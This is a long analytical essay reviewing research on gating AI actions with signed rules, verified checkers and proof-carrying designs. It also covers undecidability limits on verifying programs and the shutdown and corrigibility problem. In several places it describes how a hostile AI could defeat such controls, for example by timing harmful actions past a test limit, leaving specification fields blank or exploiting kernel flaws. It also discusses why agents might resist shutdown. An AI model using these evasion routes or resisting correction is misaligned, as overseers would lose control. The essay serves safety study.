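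Wang and colleagues suggest that a rule could need signatures from any M of N authorised people, as a parliament needs a majority. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting any given signer in a year. The chance of a fraudulent rule is then 5% with a single signer, but about 0.12% if three of five must sign and the five cases are independent. The cases may well not be independent, because signers who share an office and an employer are open to the same threats and persuasion. A higher threshold also makes it easier to block a good rule. When three of five must sign, any three signers who refuse or lose their keys can hold up an urgent correction, and when all five must sign, a single signer can.

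The module's own code has a separate terminal and key. Whoever holds that key can approve a new module, including one that ignores the rules, so the key is more valuable to an attacker than any rule-signing key. Wang and colleagues describe joint signing only for rules, but it is at least as important for the module's key.

### Three assumptions and the proof

The framework's guarantee depends on three assumptions, of which the first two are the limits already placed on the adversary:

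- **H1:** The AI and the critical system run on separate devices.
- **H2:** The AI makes no physical attack.
- **H3:** People can define a reasonable set of rules for foreseeable risks, and if the system fully enforces them, nobody can compromise it in ways that threaten society.

The proof uses a sharper form of H3, which is that there is a set of rules, Q, under which the module produces an acceptable command whatever the AI commands and whatever state the car is in.

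Wang and colleagues add three cryptographic axioms. Each public key matches exactly one private key, checking a signature recovers exactly the hash that the signer signed, and two different files never have the same hash. They also take it as given that the module's code does what its designers specified. The proof has nine formal steps, which come down to this:

1. If a signature is valid for a file, someone signed exactly that file with the matching private key.
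2. The controller loads a module only if its signature is valid, so the module now running is the one its developers signed.
3. The module loads rules only if their signature is valid, so the rules in force are the signed rules, Q.
4. The genuine module therefore corrects every command according to Q.
5. By H3, every command corrected according to Q is acceptable, so every command that leaves the module is acceptable.

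The argument does not rely on the AI's goals or intelligence, as the extreme threat model requires, but it proves less about safety than it first appears to. Steps 1 to 4 show only that the code and rules in use are the ones people signed. The safety conclusion rests entirely on H3, which is used at step 5. Step 3 also has a gap, because H3 is only the assumption that an adequate set of rules exists, and the proof needs officials to have found and signed it.

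The proof also covers only the commands that the module sends. It does not show that other commands cannot reach the brakes, which depends on the controller's operating system. The proof assumes that the module has accurate information about the car's state, so a faulty speed sensor could cause even a flawless module to apply the rule to the wrong speed.

### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues tried the module with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model OpenAI released in 2024. The model had to plan routes across grids of passable and impassable squares. They generated ten random maps of each size and tested them ten times.

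| Map size | Success, model alone | Success, model with module |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5×5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7×7 | 10% | 100% |

When the model tried to move off the road, the module rejected the move, reported the violation and let the model plan again until its next step complied.

This is a test of error correction with a cooperative model. Success meant reaching the destination, and no gate can make an AI do that. A planner trying to avoid the destination could circle on legal roads forever, and the module would approve every move. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives the general principle that a monitor that can only block actions can't enforce a requirement that something good eventually happens. The 100% result is also easy to achieve, because on any map with a route, a program that chose its moves at random would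 get there too if it could retry without limit.

Other tests came closer to hostile behaviour. The researchers altered the module's file and then the rule file, and Linux blocked both from loading. They also ran a program labelled as malicious that tried to open the port to the machinery, and Linux blocked it. These results show that the team had set up standard protections correctly. Each test was a direct attempt of the kind the protection is meant to stop, whereas the adversary in the threat model knows every flaw in the system. No existing model could stand in for that adversary in an experiment, so the claim that the rules would hold against a hostile superintelligence has to rest on the proof and its premises.

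### Why H3 is the hardest premise

One of the sample rules for cars requires the car to slow down or brake when it meets an obstacle. Putting this rule into numbers shows how much H3 assumes, even though the sample rules sound easy to write.

Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² and a stationary obstacle blocks the whole road 50 metres ahead. At speed *v*, the car needs *v*²/(2 × 8) metres to stop, so it can stop in time only if its speed is at most about 28 m/s. If the rule is a fixed limit of 30 m/s, the module will approve the AI's command to hold a steady 30 m/s. At that speed the car needs 56 metres to stop, so even if it brakes fully from that moment, it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The crash happens even though the module worked, the signature was valid and the car complied with its rules throughout.

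A better rule limits the speed *v* to 4√*d*, where *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle. This gives 28 m/s at 50 metres and 20 m/s at 25 metres, but it assumes that the brakes respond at once. If the sensors, module and brakes together take half a second, the safe speed at 50 metres falls to about 24.6 m/s. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the safe speed at 50 metres is 20 m/s even without the delay. The rule therefore needs a reliable estimate of the road's grip, and someone has to decide how pessimistic that estimate should be. Moving obstacles and drivers close behind complicate the rule further.

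The example also shows a problem with "no operation". At 25 m/s, with the same obstacle 50 metres ahead, the car needs 39 metres to stop. It covers the spare 11 metres in about 0.4 seconds. If the module blocks a bad command and sends nothing, and the car carries on at that speed, then after those 0.4 seconds no command can prevent a crash. The set of acceptable commands is empty in that state, which makes the formal version of H3 false for every possible set of rules. Good rules have to keep the car from reaching such a state, but the proof considers one command at a time and doesn't model what happens next.

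The framework allows a remedy, since a rule can replace a bad command with "brake". The module would also need to run on a clock, because an AI that sends no commands is as dangerous here as a reckless one. The proof treats silence as a "no operation" command, but in the prototype's basic logic the module acts in response to input.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) builds this into its design. A control routine runs between the AI's actions and steps in wherever waiting could break a clause of the agreement. The paper also divides the work of writing rules differently, because a crash is easy to name but it is much harder to list every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering leads to one. People state only what must hold, such as "no collision", and supply models of what each action can do. The AI must attach a proof to every action, and a small checker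 runs the action only if the proof is correct. For our car, the AI would have to prove that it can still stop in time under the worst braking that the model allows. People no longer have to write the detailed rules, but they still have to get the braking model right, so part of H3 becomes an assumption about the world model.

Wang and colleagues answer that the rules need not be permanent or universal, because officials can update them as new risks appear. That is a fair reply for risks that build up slowly or first appear as small accidents. Updating the rules helps less against the adversary the framework assumes, which would find a gap in them before officials did and might need to exploit it only once.

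### Authentic code can still have flaws

Wang and colleagues list nine ways harm could get through and argue that each is blocked. Two are human mistakes, in the module's code or in the rules. The other seven are active attacks on targets such as the module, the operating system or the signing keys. But the arguments depend on one another. Protection against bypassing the module depends on the operating system. The operating system, the module and the signing software all depend on the trusted computing platform, a security chip and its software that check signatures as the machine starts. The rule files depend on the module, the signing software and the secrecy of the private key. The paper's only argument for the platform's own security is that it can protect itself if nobody attacks the hardware.

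Much therefore depends on the platform. The chip can use a signature to check that the operating system loaded is the version its makers approved, but a valid signature doesn't show that this version is free of mistakes. Wang and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that the chip ensures the operating system executes "as intended, free from compromise".

The prototype runs on Linux, which has no proof of correctness. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) cites a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel that could give a program more privileges than it should have and had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. Every signed copy of an affected version contained the flaw. Against an all-knowing adversary, the prototype's guarantee holds only if Linux has no flaw that the AI can reach from its side of the connection.

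The module itself is easier to verify because it is small and its inputs are limited. The paper names suitable tools for proving it correct but reports no such proof for the prototype. It also suggests building the module from existing rule engines, including one developed by NASA, because engineers have relied on them for years. But that record is weak evidence that the engines are free of faults that only a deliberate search would find.

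These weaknesses can be repaired. Replacing Linux with a verified kernel such as seL4 and publishing a proof of the module's code would give the guarantee much stronger support than it has in the prototype.

### Unlimited intelligence with limited computing

Signatures can withstand an adversary with "infinite intelligence" only if that doesn't include unlimited computing power. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, so a machine with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one passed. Hashes depend on the same limit. A 256-bit hash has 2^256 possible values and there are more possible files than that, so some different files must share a hash. The axiom that different files never share a hash is therefore false as written. Wang and colleagues defend it by noting that a chance collision is astronomically unlikely, but the danger comes from an adversary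 who searches for one.

It is coherent to assume an adversary with perfect insight and a finite computer, but a guarantee against it requires a stronger cryptographic assumption than engineers usually rely on. Engineers trust the standard schemes because able people have spent decades looking for fast attacks on them and found none. This is good evidence about what people can do. An adversary with perfect insight would already know the best attack, so the guarantee holds only if no fast attack exists.

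Nobody has proved that digital signatures are hard to forge. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, an open question in mathematics, because forgery would be easy if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that exhaustive search is the only way for an infinitely intelligent AI to break a cryptographic system. Their paper names RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 as suitable signature algorithms, but a large enough quantum computer would break all three using a method known since 1994. Designers can switch to newer algorithms that they expect to resist quantum computers, but nobody has proved that those are secure either.

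Signatures are still a reasonable choice. This premise has probably been examined more closely, and by more people, than any of the others. An operator has more reason to worry about the rules and the operating system.

### What three other designs assume

Three other papers from 2026 put a checker between an AI and its actions. They cover software agents (AI systems that use tools such as web browsers, files and payment systems) rather than cars.

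Moon and Varshney assume that the AI may choose any action from a fixed list, and prove that the surrounding program never carries out a forbidden one. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, using a list of four kinds of action. The verified program reads files only inside one folder, uses only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. The guarantee weakens as the list broadens, and would rule out almost nothing if the list included "run any program".

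David and colleagues write contracts for AI agents that test website security. A contract states which targets are in scope, which actions the operator allows or forbids, what usage limits apply and where the agent may send its findings. In their example, a client allows at most 10,000 requests to its own sites, all of two read-only kinds, and reports may go only to the operator. A monitor checks every request against the contract and the history so far. A computer-checked proof shows that the actions the monitor lets through always satisfy the contract.

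*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the AI has to submit each action as a structured request. A logic solver then checks whether the request is consistent with the current state and a fixed set of safety axioms. In a simulated payment task with a limit of 500 on total spending, the solver made the right decision in every trial with five AI models. A simpler check that looked at each payment by itself was right only half the time with four of the five, because it kept no running total. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average. Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe these experiments as illustrations rather than a statistical measure of security.

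The three papers need much the same things to be true.

| | Moon and Varshney | David and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way round the checker | Every outside effect goes through the action menu | The monitor sees every relevant effect before it happens | The agent can reach its environment only through the solver |
| Adequate rules | The policy captures the intended safety | The operator has written the contract correctly | Experts have listed every dangerous change of state |
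| Faithful description | Recorded events match real effects | Each effect is reported correctly, including any data it discloses | The request means what the system will then do |
| Outside the guarantee | Truthfulness, manipulation, faults in lower-level software and hardware | Content of messages, timing, intent | Physical attack, leaks through side effects of computation |
| Tried on | One small framework | A formal model only | Two small simulated scenarios |

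The first two rows restate problems already present in Governable AI. H1, H2 and the operating system's port controls are meant to stop anything bypassing the module, and H3 requires the rules to be adequate. Wu and colleagues are the most candid about this, conceding that their verifier proves only that the AI has broken none of the stated axioms, not that it has done nothing unsafe.

The need for a faithful description is easier to overlook. Suppose that a payment of 480 carries a fee of between 0 and 30, and that total spending must stay within 500. The solver in Wu and colleagues' design checks whether the payment is consistent with the limit. It is, because a fee of 10 would bring the total to 490, but a fee of 30 would bring it to 510. Consistency is enough when the request specifies every detail of the outcome, as it does in their examples. Otherwise the checker has to show that every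 possible outcome is safe, as Ciliberto and colleagues require of each proof.

Moon and Varshney report a subtler failure in writing rules. They used AI models to produce the formal specification and the proof, and added tests to catch empty specifications. When their template for safety properties did not fit the agent under study, a model that could see the agent's code left one field of the template blank. The rule about that field then held automatically because the field contained nothing that could violate it. The proof checker and all the extra tests accepted the result. This gap arose without ill intent, but a hostile AI that helped write the rules could leave one on purpose.

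All three designs also assume that refusing is safe. In Wu and colleagues' proof, a blocked action leaves the system exactly as it was. That holds for a bank balance, but a car keeps moving when a command to brake is blocked. Much software work resembles the bank balance, which is a good reason to expect these methods to succeed there first. Power grid control is an exception, because an agent running it can do harm by failing to act in time, and blocking its commands would not prevent that.

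### When the output is advice

Every design described here needs the AI's output to become, at some point, an action that a machine can compare with a rule. When the AI writes a recommendation instead, a person takes the place of the brakes, reading it and deciding what to do. The checker can detect that a document has arrived, but it has no action to compare with a rule.

A gate can still determine which files the AI reads, who receives its reports, how much computing it uses and when it has to stop. If a hospital asks an AI for advice on treatment, these limits can keep patients' records inside the building and stop the AI from ordering drugs itself, but they can't check whether the advice is right. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and manipulation outside their guarantee, and David and colleagues exclude the content of permitted messages. In the terms of Governable AI, officials would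 have to define the set of acceptable advice before anyone could state H3.

An AI with few possible outputs is easier to control, partly because people can check every output in advance. If the AI can only choose among eight treatment plans, doctors can examine all eight beforehand and remove any that would be dangerous for every patient. But if it can write 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^400 possible texts, far too many to check. Restricting the AI to a few outputs makes it much less useful as an adviser, and it could still choose a plan that doesn't suit the patient.

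Some advice contains parts that a machine can check. For example, a rule can reject a drug dose above a fixed maximum even when it can't assess the diagnosis behind it. For the parts that no formula captures, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties to a contract appoint an expert, which may be an AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as the truth. In their example of a travel agent, the contract requires hotels to score at least 7 out of 10 with such an expert. The system guarantees that the expert gave the hotel at least a 7, but not that the family will like it, because nobody has proved anything about the expert's judgement.

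Research raises a further problem when it produces software. Suppose an AI behind a perfect gate designs a new program for a hospital's infusion pumps, and the hospital installs it. The gate records a file leaving by a permitted route, but it has no control over the commands the program then sends to the pumps. The hospital can put a second enforcement module, with its own rules, in front of the pumps. Otherwise someone has to establish, before the program runs, what it will do.

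## What no checker can decide about a program

If an AI writes software for a hospital's infusion pumps, the hospital would like a tool that can determine from the code whether the program could ever give a dangerous dose. Mathematicians have known since 1936 that no such tool can be right about every program. Some researchers infer from this that nobody can contain or govern an advanced AI, but that doesn't follow, because people can refuse to run a program they can't judge.

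### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts to ten stops, but one that starts at zero and keeps adding one until it reaches a negative number runs forever. The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one or run forever.

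Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem in every case. Suppose someone had a perfect checker that always answered either "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker exists. Computer scientists call a question undecidable when no single method answers it correctly in every case. Individual cases may still be easy, as with the program that counts to ten.

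Hard cases need not involve such a trick. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproved, is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18. The program is harmless exactly when the conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe would mean proving the conjecture.

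Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, such as "at some point outputs the letter X", no checker can determine for every program whether it has that property. The proof uses a program that never does anything visible and a second program that differs from it in the property. A combined program silently runs an arbitrary computation, then behaves like the second program if the computation ends, and like the first if it never does. A checker for the property could therefore be used to determine whether the computation ends, which no checker can do in general.

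The theorem covers only a program's behaviour. A checker can easily tell whether its text exceeds 100 lines or contains a particular instruction, and an operator can use such checks to decide what to run.

### Alfonseca's argument that containment is incomputable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting problem to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint published in a journal in 2021. They assume that people have already written a flawless control strategy in exact code. The strategy still has to determine whether a given program, with given data about the world, will harm humans.

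They then construct a program that runs an arbitrary computation and afterwards harms people. The computation itself harms nobody, so the program is safe exactly when the computation never ends. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker can exist. Since a superintelligent machine could run any program, they conclude that containing one is incomputable.

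This conclusion depends on an unusually demanding definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A strategy that sometimes blocked harmless actions would not qualify. By this standard, keeping a harmless machine switched off does not count as containing it. People who want to limit an AI's effects usually accept a weaker standard, because they can tolerate some unnecessary refusals.

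The proof also gives the program a single, explicit operation that harms people. An enforcement module like the one Wang and colleagues propose could block that operation when the program reached it, without having to predict what the program would do. Outside the proof, operations are rarely labelled as harmful, since the same dose of a drug may cure one patient and kill another. But that difficulty comes from describing the world, and would remain even if the halting problem could be solved.

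The paper illustrates how hard prediction is with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many marks as possible before stopping. In 2016, about 40 of the programs with five internal states were still unresolved. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024 with a machine-checked proof. The general problem is undecidable, but people could still work through a finite list of hard cases.

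### Violations can be confirmed but compliance cannot

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that receives programs from an AI and must decide from the code whether each may run. It has one rulebook of permitted programs and another of forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. For example, a certificate that a program opens a safe could be the number of steps the program takes to open it. The gatekeeper can check this by running the program for that many steps.

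| Rule | Can certificates confirm every violation? | Can they confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same text whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

A program that opens the safe does so after a finite number of steps, so watching it for long enough will reveal any violation of the first rule. No amount of watching can prove that the safe will stay shut, and no other kind of certificate can prove it for every safe program, because of programs like the one Alfonseca and colleagues built. The secrecy rule is harder to check, because observation can't always confirm even a violation. Two texts that match so far may differ later, and if one is shorter than the other, the missing part may still be coming. Under the third rule, past answers don't show that the next customer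 will get one, and a customer who is still waiting may yet be answered.

Pérez-Acle proves a general principle behind these results. Certificates can confirm every program that has a given visible property only if a finite record of a program's actions is always enough to establish the property, whatever the program does later. Rule writers can use this by requiring steps that a finite record can confirm, such as "Publish a signed statement before acting." But the record shows only that the program took the required step, and its later actions may still do harm.

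A longer rulebook will still omit some safe programs. For any rulebook that never clears an unsafe program, one can write a program that searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe only if it finds one. If the rulebook contained that certificate, the program would find it and open the safe, so the rulebook would have cleared an unsafe program. The rulebook therefore can't contain the certificate, and it never clears the program, even though the program searches forever and does no harm. This program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates. The rulebook's owners can add the program to it, but the enlarged rulebook will omit another safe program.

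### What a time limit buys

Operators can make the question decidable by asking only whether a program opens the safe within its first T steps. A checker can then run the program for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effect. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, even if it analyses the code instead of running it.

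The proof uses another contrary program, which runs the checker on its own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". Any verdict that arrives with enough time left for the program to act is wrong, so a checker that is always right must use roughly the whole limit. The contrary program can be short because it stores the limit T as a number, and a limit of a trillion steps takes only about 40 bits to write.

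Every question about a real computer is decidable in principle, because its memory is finite and a program that returns to an earlier state will loop forever. But even with only 64 bits of memory, a program could run for about 1.8 × 10^19 steps before repeating a state, which would take 585 years at a billion steps a second. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right about such programs needs time on roughly that order in the worst case, and at least about as much memory as the programs it checks.

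### Random programs and programs written against the checker

To see how often these problems arise in ordinary code, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those broke the rule almost at once. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2% and a 32-step test wrongly passed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

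These figures exclude programs whose long-run behaviour Pérez-Acle could not establish, and a very late violation would be most likely to occur in one of those. Even the longest tests wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the programs that complied with the secrecy rule. Each of these programs published the same endless sequence in both of its runs but at different speeds, so one run's output was always behind when the test stopped.

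In another experiment, Pérez-Acle took eight checkers and eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps, and for each combination generated a program designed to defeat that checker. The checker that ran every program for the full limit was right each time. The other seven, including one that ran programs for half the limit and one that scanned their text for the forbidden operation, were wrong every time.

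Even if the 128-step test has a perfect record on a developer's ordinary code, a hostile AI that knows about the test can submit a program that waits until step 129. The developer couldn't foresee this from the test's record. Under the extreme threat model, the AI also has the checker's source code, which is all it needs to write a contrary program.

Counting all seven checkers as failures treats wrong refusals and wrong permissions as equal. One checker forbade everything, so the program written against it did nothing harmful, and the checker's only error was refusing that program. A wrong refusal loses some useful work, whereas a wrong permission may let a hostile AI do something that nobody can undo. If operators accept wrong refusals, they can have a fast checker that never lets a forbidden action through, even when an adversary knows exactly how it works.

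### Refusing what nobody can prove safe

The argument from undecidability to ungovernable AI runs roughly as follows:

1. No checker can sort every program correctly into safe and unsafe.
2. An advanced AI is a program, and it can write programs of any kind.
3. Nobody can therefore establish whether a given AI, or a program it writes, is safe.
4. Nobody can therefore govern it.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. Every checker fails on some program, but it need not be the same program for each. Nobody has to run a program that a checker can't clear, either. Rice's theorem applies to operating-system kernels, yet the seL4 team was able to prove its kernel correct because they designed it with the proof in mind.

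The fourth step treats governing a system as if it required predicting all its behaviour. The 2026 paper *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Turing's result and related work by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. An ordinary laptop, which can also run any program that fits in its memory, is unpredictable in the same sense. But if its owner removes all the networking hardware, it can't send an email, whatever program it runs.

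In Pérez-Acle's formulation of the alternative, P is the set of all programs that comply with the rules, and O is the set that the operator needs to run. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list, A, that includes everything in O and nothing outside P. Such a list can exist even though no checker can recognise P itself. For instance, Linux's verifier for small programs that extend its kernel admits only those it can prove safe. The Ethereum blockchain limits the computation in each transaction, and therefore how long any program can run. The proof-carrying code that Tegmark and Omohundro recommend works on the same principle.

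Operators give up usefulness when they take this approach. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions through methods that return a verdict only when it can be proved. The methods settled 98.2% of the programs for the safe-opening rule but only 42.6% of the resolved programs for secrecy, and made no errors. A cruder method, which admitted only models with no forbidden operation, accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. These are toy systems, so the exact percentages don't carry over to real software, but they suggest that simple lists of forbidden operations exclude more useful work as programs become more complicated.

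Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a superintelligence under such restrictions could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. That may be true, but their theorem does not support this claim about usefulness.

The claim is strong if the operator applies the policy to whole AI systems. Nobody has proved that any leading AI model will behave well in general, so a rule against running unproved models would exclude all of them. The claim is weaker if the policy applies only to the actions and programs that an AI submits, because the AI can then reason without restriction. The hospital could accept only pump software from the AI that is simple enough to verify and keeps every dose below a fixed limit. How much valuable work would pass such a check is an empirical question,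 and the answer probably varies a great deal between tasks.

### Complexity as a barrier to proof

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant AI decisions above any given level of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Hasan applies this measure to AI decisions by encoding each one as a string containing the input, the output and the policy it should follow. If he is right, refusing everything unproved would have a much larger downside, because it would also block compliant decisions that the verifier can't certify.

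His theorem proves the narrower claim that, for large enough *n*, a sound proof system can never prove the combined statement "this string complies with the policy, and its complexity is greater than *n*". If it could do so for *n* equal to one billion, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print the string. The program would need only a description of the proof system and about 30 bits for the number one billion. But the proof would establish that no program of a billion bits or fewer can print that string.

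The obstacle is therefore proving that a string is complex, and proving that it complies with a rule may still be easy. A log of a million randomly chosen speeds, all below 30 miles an hour, is very complex, but anyone can check that it obeys a 30-mile-an-hour limit by reading down the list. Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with his conclusion. Checking those proofs still requires a fixed verifier, and if no fixed verifier could certify complex decisions, the proofs would not exist.

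### Machines built to halt

Another response is to build AI from parts whose behaviour people can check. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that no method can judge whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and argues that designers should build alignment into the system's architecture. It presents this argument as support for Tegmark and Omohundro's programme.

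Their main example is an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations for each input and therefore always halts. This makes the question decidable, because if the input has L bits, one could run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and judge every output. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), gives 2^80 as an example of a tractable number of steps. But 80 bits hold only about ten characters of text, and checking 2^80 inputs at a billion a second would take 38 million years.

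Melo and colleagues suggest a filter as a less demanding method. A judge function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless substitute. This is close to the enforcement module in Governable AI and depends on much the same premise, that someone can write a judge that recognises bad outputs. They acknowledge that writing one is the main difficulty in practice.

The guarantee can also fail when developers turn a network into an agent. Each pass through the network ends, but an agent runs the network in a loop that may never end. The 2024 version proposes a step counter that forces the system into a final state. It also concedes that halting makes alignment decidable but does not ensure it. For example, a program could open every valve in a chemical plant and then halt.

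Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects to this approach in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot published a proof that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita argues from this that checking one finite machine gives no guarantee that covers all possible machines. This is correct, but an operator needs a guarantee only for the machines it runs. The objection becomes serious if the AI can turn itself into a different machine after the check.

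### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, for a broad class of such rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the change preserves its safety status. He concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a system known to be safe now will still be safe after its next change, so only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have lasting safety certificates.

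Gumbau Mezquita's own example shows that the second claim does not follow from the first. In it, a "safe" program is one that answers every input, and the modification makes the program answer only the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at the next step. Anyone who knows that the program is safe now can predict this with certainty, and only whether it is safe now is undecidable. Under other modification rules the future is undecidable, but the theorem does not establish this for every rule it covers. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that the impossibility may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of self-changes, though this would somewhat limit the system's ability to improve.

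He also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own. This is a fair objection to supervisors that must judge everything the first system might do, but it doesn't apply to a small proof checker, such as the 300-line one for Metamath, which can reject anything without a valid proof.

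*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each update an AI proposes to itself. It proves that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else for all possible updates. The proof uses an update that runs the gate on itself, performs badly if the gate accepts it, and would have performed well if the gate rejects it. The result also rules out gates that make random choices and have at most a one in three chance of error on every update. Hiding the gate's code makes such an update harder to write, but the flaw remains, and an AI may learn to predict the gate by watching which updates it accepts. Hiding the code doesn't help at all under the extreme threat model.

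Either half of the requirement is easy to meet alone. A gate can avoid accepting bad updates by rejecting every update, or avoid missing good ones by accepting every update. A more useful gate accepts an update only with a proof that it is an improvement. If its proof system is sound, this gate accepts only real improvements, but it misses infinitely many others. This is another case of conservative admission, and it slows progress.

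Developers might settle for a gate that sometimes makes mistakes, but small errors accumulate when a system keeps changing. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for such a gate. The chances of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite total over all future changes, while the chances of accepting a good change must add up without limit, so that improvement never stops. Suppose a gate faces one dangerous proposal a day and has an independent 1% chance of accepting each one. After 100 days, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 63%. If its error rate instead halved every day, the total risk would never exceed 2%, but the gate would have to keep getting more accurate forever without rejecting nearly everything.

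Time limits help here as well. When Moser and colleagues score updates only on what they do within a fixed number of steps, the gate can test every proposal on a finite list and pick out a real improvement in that score if there is one. The contrary update no longer works, because it runs out of time while running the gate inside itself. But the score can now rise while the program gets worse at what people care about. For example, a program might solve ten tasks correctly but take too long on all of them, so its timed score is 0. If each update makes one task fast and breaks another, then after five updates the timed score is 5 and the gate has approved every step, but the program solves only five tasks instead of ten. This can happen without any hostile intent. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

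The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person's judgement is not an algorithm in the sense the proofs require. This leaves room for human oversight but does not ensure that the person will judge well. Such oversight also assumes that the system will still accept a refusal, or let people reverse an update they regret.

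## Keeping the human power to correct and shut down

People who regret an update need a way to reverse it or to turn the system off. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt describe a shutdown as a chain of events in which the AI acts, a person decides whether to order a shutdown, the AI decides whether to obey, and the machine stops or keeps running. They sensibly treat the decision to obey and the stopping as separate events, since an AI might refuse the order and lose power anyway, or obey while a copy of it keeps running in another country.

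The power to stop an AI depends on whether the AI accepts shutdown, whether people can force it to shut down if it refuses, and whether they would decide to do so in time. Most of the mathematical work is about whether an AI accepts shutdown, and a hostile AI would not.

### Why a machine might resist shutdown

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to object to being turned off, because it can't achieve the goal once it has stopped running. Some commentators have argued instead that a machine would have no reason to object unless someone programmed it to preserve itself.

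In their 2015 work on corrigibility, Soares and colleagues studied how to design agents that humans can correct and shut down. One possible solution is to reward the agent for accepting shutdown. Suppose that a robot values finishing its task at 100 and shutdown at 20. If the designers add a bonus of less than 80 for shutdown, the robot still does better by disabling its off switch. If they add more than 80, it does better by switching itself off at once. At exactly 80, it is indifferent between the two. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), this indifference was the best that Soares and colleagues could achieve. An indifferent robot has no reason either to disable the switch or to keep it working.

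The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that the shutdown problem follows from fairly ordinary assumptions about preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his result for an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Four of the six conditions are that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C, that its ranking of two options stays the same when a third becomes available, that it prefers a higher chance of a better result, and that it plans by working backwards from the last step. An agent that meets all six conditions picks the action whose results it prefers. It prevents shutdown if it expects to do more good by running, and it presses the button itself if it expects to do more good by stopping. Designers who want an agent that always leaves the button to people have to make it break at least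 one of the conditions.

Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that agents tend to avoid shutdown under a wide range of possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat, and that a result about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. These are good reasons not to predict that AI systems in general will resist shutdown, but they matter less for a guarantee, which fails if even one of the systems it covers resists.

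### The off-switch game

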